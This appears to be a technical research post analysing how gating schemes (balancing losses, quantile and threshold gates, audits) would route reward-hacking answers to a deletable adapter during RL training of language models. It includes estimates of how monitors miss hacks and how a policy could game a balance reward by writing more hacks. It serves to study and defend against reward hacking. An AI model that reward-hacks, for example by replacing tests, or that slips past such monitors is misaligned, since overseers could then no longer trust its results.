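Nobody appears to have tried a balancing loss or a quantile gate on reward hacking, so the estimates below are calculations based on experiments with GRAFT and with mixture-of-experts models. They suggest that a uniform balancing loss would be most harmful early in training, when hacks are rare, and a fixed quantile would be most harmful late in training, when hacks are common. The forget adapter's share has to rise and fall with the hack rate, and a gate can't adjust that share reliably without some information about which answers are hacks.

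### The nearest experiments

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing the Experts*, come closest to this question. They used GRPO to train models with several LoRA adapters and a router, and report that adding the usual balancing techniques from supervised training didn't solve routing collapse. Their method, RO-GRPO, makes routing statistics part of the reward. However, the task was mathematical reasoning, not reward hacking. vGROUT routed hacks by a score, but its comparisons varied the direction used to compute the score, not the share of answers that passed.

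Rewarding balance could backfire with a forget adapter, because the policy could even out the loads by writing more hacks. Suppose a hack and a correct solution both earn 1, and answers routed to the forget adapter earn an extra 0.1 while that adapter has less than half of the load. A hack routed there then earns 1.1, and training makes hacks more common until they make up half of the batch.

### Limits set by the share alone

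Let $h$ be the share of trajectories that contain hacks, and $q$ the share that the gate sends to the forget adapter alone. However good its scores are, the gate can't catch more hacks than there are, or more than it routes. At most $\min(h, q)$ of all trajectories are therefore correctly routed hacks. Dividing by $q$ and by $h$ gives

$$\text{precision} \le \min\Big(1, \frac{h}{q}\Big), \qquad \text{recall} \le \min\Big(1, \frac{q}{h}\Big).$$

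Both can reach 1 only if $q = h$.

In GRAFT's main experiment, 4.7% of answers were hacks before reinforcement learning, and the combined model later replaced the test in up to 38%. The 4.7% covers every kind of hack and the 38% only one, so the late total may have been slightly higher. Out of 1,000 trajectories, that is 47 hacks early and 380 late. The table shows the best possible results for two fixed shares. Honest answers include failed attempts.

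| | Honest answers routed by mistake | Hacks missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% share, early | 53 | 0 | 47% | 100% |
| 10% share, late | 0 | 280 | 100% | 26% |
| 50% share, early | 453 | 0 | 9.4% | 100% |
| 50% share, late | 120 | 0 | 76% | 100% |

A gate that picked answers at random would have an early precision of 4.7%. With a 50% share, perfect scores only double that.

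As with the two languages of unequal size, the purity and utilisation measures of Falke and colleagues wouldn't reveal the problem. In the third row, utilisation is perfect, and average purity is 95% because the forget adapter's data are 90.6% honest and the rest are 100% honest.

### From errors to updates

Under GRAFT's weights, an honest answer that the gate misroutes doesn't update the retain adapter and counts double for the forget adapter. With a 50% share early in training, the retain adapter learns from 500 honest answers. The forget adapter learns from the same 500 and from another 453 at double weight, for a total weight of 1,406. If each adapter learns in proportion to these weights, the retain adapter acquires 26% of the honest skill.

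In the earlier example, two adapters together raised the solve rate from 60% to 80%, and deleting one left it at 71%. Deletion would leave it at 66% with this gate, or 70% with a 10% share. These estimates omit anchor updates, which would make the drop smaller.

It also treats honest answers as interchangeable, which makes the gate look better than it is. A gate that ranks answers by score fills the rest of its quota with the honest answers that look most like hacks. If these share a technique, such as a legitimate shortcut, the retain adapter may never learn it, even though the gate withholds only a few percent of the honest answers.

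The gate's mistakes also change the advantages, because GRAFT leaves flagged answers out of the baseline. Suppose a group contains one correct solution with reward 1 and three honest failures with reward 0. If the gate flags the correct solution, the baseline comes only from the failures, so their advantages are all zero. The retain adapter then learns nothing from this group, and the forget adapter learns the correct solution at double weight.

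Missed hacks update both adapters. In the rough calculation for weak monitors, the retain adapter took $(1-\text{recall})/2$ of each increase in the log-odds of hacking. With a fixed share $q$ and perfect scores, recall is 100% until hacks exceed $q$ and $q/h$ afterwards. If the combined model's hack rate rises to $H$, the retain adapter's log-odds therefore rise by

$$\frac{1}{2}\int_{q}^{H}\Big(1-\frac{q}{h}\Big)\frac{dh}{h(1-h)}.$$

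The table gives the hack rate after deletion, starting from 4.7%.

| Final hack rate with both adapters | No gate | 10% share, perfect scores | Gate without errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 15% | 7% | 4.7% |
| 97% | 56% | 29% | 4.7% |

So a 10% share would be tolerable if hacking levelled off at 38%, but poor if hacking became dominant. Absorption would lower these figures. But a quantile gate misses the lowest-scoring hacks, which least resemble what it is designed to detect. Ward and colleagues' test of GRAFT at 25% recall doesn't cover this case, because its misses were random.

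### Five gates on the same answers

Real scores for honest answers and hacks overlap. Suppose both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and honest answers average 0 while hacks average 3. This would be a very good score, since a random hack would outrank a random honest answer 98% of the time. The table compares gates that use this score with GRAFT's monitor, which reads the returned test instead. All numbers are out of 1,000 trajectories.

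| Gate | Early: honest answers withheld | Early: hacks missed | Late: honest answers withheld | Late: hacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform loss (50% share) | 453 | 0 | 126 | 6 |
| Fixed quantile (10% share) | 57 | 4 | 0 | 280 |
| Fixed threshold of 1.5 | 64 | 3 | 41 | 25 |
| Quantile reset to the true hack rate | 11 | 11 | 32 | 32 |
| GRAFT's monitor | 0 | 27 | 0 | up to about 27 |

The uniform row assumes that the loss achieves its target and that the router has learned to rank hacks first. Neither the loss nor the reward would train it to do this, so a real router might well split the answers by some other feature.

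"Equal load" is also ambiguous when unflagged answers update both adapters. If load means the number of answers that update an adapter, the forget adapter's load is 1,024 in each round of the main experiment. The retain adapter's load is 1,024 minus the number of flagged answers, plus 64 anchor answers. The loads are equal when the gate flags 64 answers, or 6.25%. That target depends on how many anchor answers the developers chose and is unrelated to hacking. Without anchors, the loads would be equal only if the gate flagged nothing.

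The fixed threshold does surprisingly well because the share of answers it routes changes with the data, from 11% early in training to 40% late, without being adjusted. But it depends on a given score meaning the same thing as the policy changes. If training raised every score by 1, the threshold would withhold 294 of the 953 honest answers early in training. If training lowered every score by 1, it would miss 117 of the 380 hacks late in training.

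Such a shift in scores makes a fixed threshold fail but doesn't affect a quantile gate that recalculates its threshold. The quantile gate fails when the hack rate changes. If more answers than before score above 1.5, either change could be the cause, and the scores alone may not show which.

GRAFT's monitor flags only 20 of the 47 early hacks, a recall of 43%, but it has no quota, so the number it flags can then rise with the number of replaced tests. The monitor's perfect precision comes from the design of the experiment. A language model monitor would make other mistakes, and Ward and colleagues haven't tested one.

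### Resetting the share from audits

Developers could reset a quantile gate by auditing a random sample of answers, for instance with held-out tests, and using the hack rate in the sample as the new share. With $n$ audits, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{h(1-h)}{n}}.$$

With 100 audits, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points when the true rate is 4.7%, and 4.9 points when it is 38%. The early estimate, at 4.7%, is less useful because its error is almost half the rate itself. Two standard errors either way would cover 0.5% to 8.9%. Reducing that error to 1 point would take about 450 audits, nearly half of a round in GRAFT's main experiment.

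When hacks are rare, setting the share too low does more harm than setting it too high, so it makes sense to set it somewhat above the estimate. With perfect scores, a share 2.1 points too low misses 21 of the 47 hacks (45%), while one 2.1 points too high withholds 21 of the 953 honest answers (2%). The audited answers don't need the gate, since the training code can route them by their true labels.

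How often to audit depends on how fast the hack rate changes. If it rose evenly from 4.7% to 38% over GRAFT's 200 steps, it would gain about 3.3 points every 20 steps. Ten audits of 100 answers each, one every 20 steps, would then be roughly enough to track it. But the rate could also rise much faster. *vGROUT first-hack bootstrap (Qwen3-4B, seed 43)* reports that the model hacked in about 6.6% of its training answers at step 10, and that the step-20 checkpoint hacked in about 84% of its answers in a deployment evaluation. However, the model card for the step-20 checkpoint, *vgrout-bootstrap-leetcode-s43*, gives a hack rate of about 9%.

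The two figures may come from different kinds of measurement, or one may be a mistake. A quantile gate with its share fixed at 6.6% could reach a recall of at most 73% at step 20 if the hack rate was 9%, but at most 8% if it was 84%.

### What carries over from mixture-of-experts models

Some of the engineering behind load balancing carries over, though the target of equal load doesn't. The clearest example is measuring the share of selected answers over the whole batch. GRPO produces a group of answers for each prompt, and some prompts lead to far more hacking than others. If ten prompts have ten answers each, and the only hacks are the ten answers to one prompt, a gate that selects 10% of all 100 answers can pick exactly those ten. If it has to select 10% of each group instead, it picks one hack and nine honest answers, so precision and recall both fall to 10%. Balancing experts within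 each micro-batch has the same fault.

A gate can route the correct total share of answers while making errors that cancel out. Similarly, an expert can have an equal overall load but receive a disproportionate share of images, a problem that *Relax Within, Balance Across* addresses. Suppose half of the answers come from coding tasks, where 20% are hacks, and half from arithmetic tasks, where none are. A gate that routes 10% of each matches the overall hack rate of 10%, but at least half of the answers it routes are honest, and it misses at least half of the hacks. The gate should therefore use statistics from the whole batch, and developers should check the results for each type of task.

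Bounded corrections also apply to gradient routing. An audit of 100 answers will sometimes find no hacks by chance, and a gate that set its routed share to zero in response would route nothing until the next audit. Moving the share only halfway towards each new estimate avoids this. It also reduces the share's standard error from 2.1 to about 1.2 percentage points while the true rate is stable.

The corrections must be faster than in pretraining, though. With the moving average that Sun and colleagues use, 82% of an initial error in the threshold would remain after 200 steps, the full length of GRAFT's main experiment. Their 4,000 steps of preparation would be 20 times as long as that experiment. While the threshold is too high, nearly every answer updates both adapters, so the anchor updates are almost the only thing that makes the adapters different.

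Finally, load has to be checked against what the modules can do, and an overall score may not be enough for that. Falke and colleagues trained 98 configurations on their data set of eight languages and found that the validation loss closely tracked how well a router combined purity with utilisation. When they trained the same configurations on an ordinary mix of text, the loss no longer tracked this. Similarly, the combined model's reward could be equally high whether the hacks are in one adapter or in both.

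### What to measure during training

Running each adapter alone remains the most direct check, and measurements of the gate can then help to explain a bad result.

| Measurement | What a bad result looks like |
|---|---|
| Hack rate with both adapters, the retain adapter alone and the forget adapter alone | the model hacks with the retain adapter alone |
| Task score in the same three settings | the model needs the forget adapter to solve the task |
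| Routed share, for each type of task | the share stays the same while hacking rises |
| Audited precision | the gate withholds many honest answers |
| Audited recall | many hacks update both adapters |

Each hack rate should be reported with the adapter setting and prompts used to measure it. For example, the step-10 checkpoint from vGROUT had a hack rate of 6.6% in training and about zero on held-out problems with the forget adapter removed.

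The samples must also be large enough. In the main experiment, the hack rate was 4.7% before reinforcement learning and 1.6% after the deletion. With 100 answers from each model, this difference is only about 1.3 standard errors and could easily be due to chance, whereas with 500 answers from each, it is 2.8 standard errors.

Recall is harder to audit than precision because the missed hacks are scattered among the unrouted answers. Suppose the gate routes 10% of answers. Auditors check 50 of these and find 40 hacks, so precision is 80%. They also check 50 unrouted answers and find one hack, or 2%. Per 1,000 answers, the gate would then catch 80 hacks and miss 18, a recall of 82%. If the auditors had found no hacks in the unrouted sample, the true share of hacks among unrouted answers could be as high as 6%, and recall as low as 60%. Most of the audits should therefore go to the unrouted answers.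 All of these figures leave out hacks that the auditors don't recognise.

A fixed quantile keeps the routed share constant, so an increase in hacking can show up in the threshold instead. In the example with overlapping scores, routing 10% requires a threshold of about 1.6 early and 3.6 late. Drifting scores could also cause such a rise, so it is a reason to run an audit but doesn't prove that hacking has increased.

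A fixed set of saved answers would help detect drift in the gate itself. Sun and colleagues compared the experts a model selected for the same tokens at different checkpoints. They divided the number of selections common to both checkpoints by the number made at either. If a gate routes 100 of the saved answers to the module at one checkpoint and 100 at the next, with 60 in common, the overlap is 60/140, or 43%, even though the load hasn't changed.
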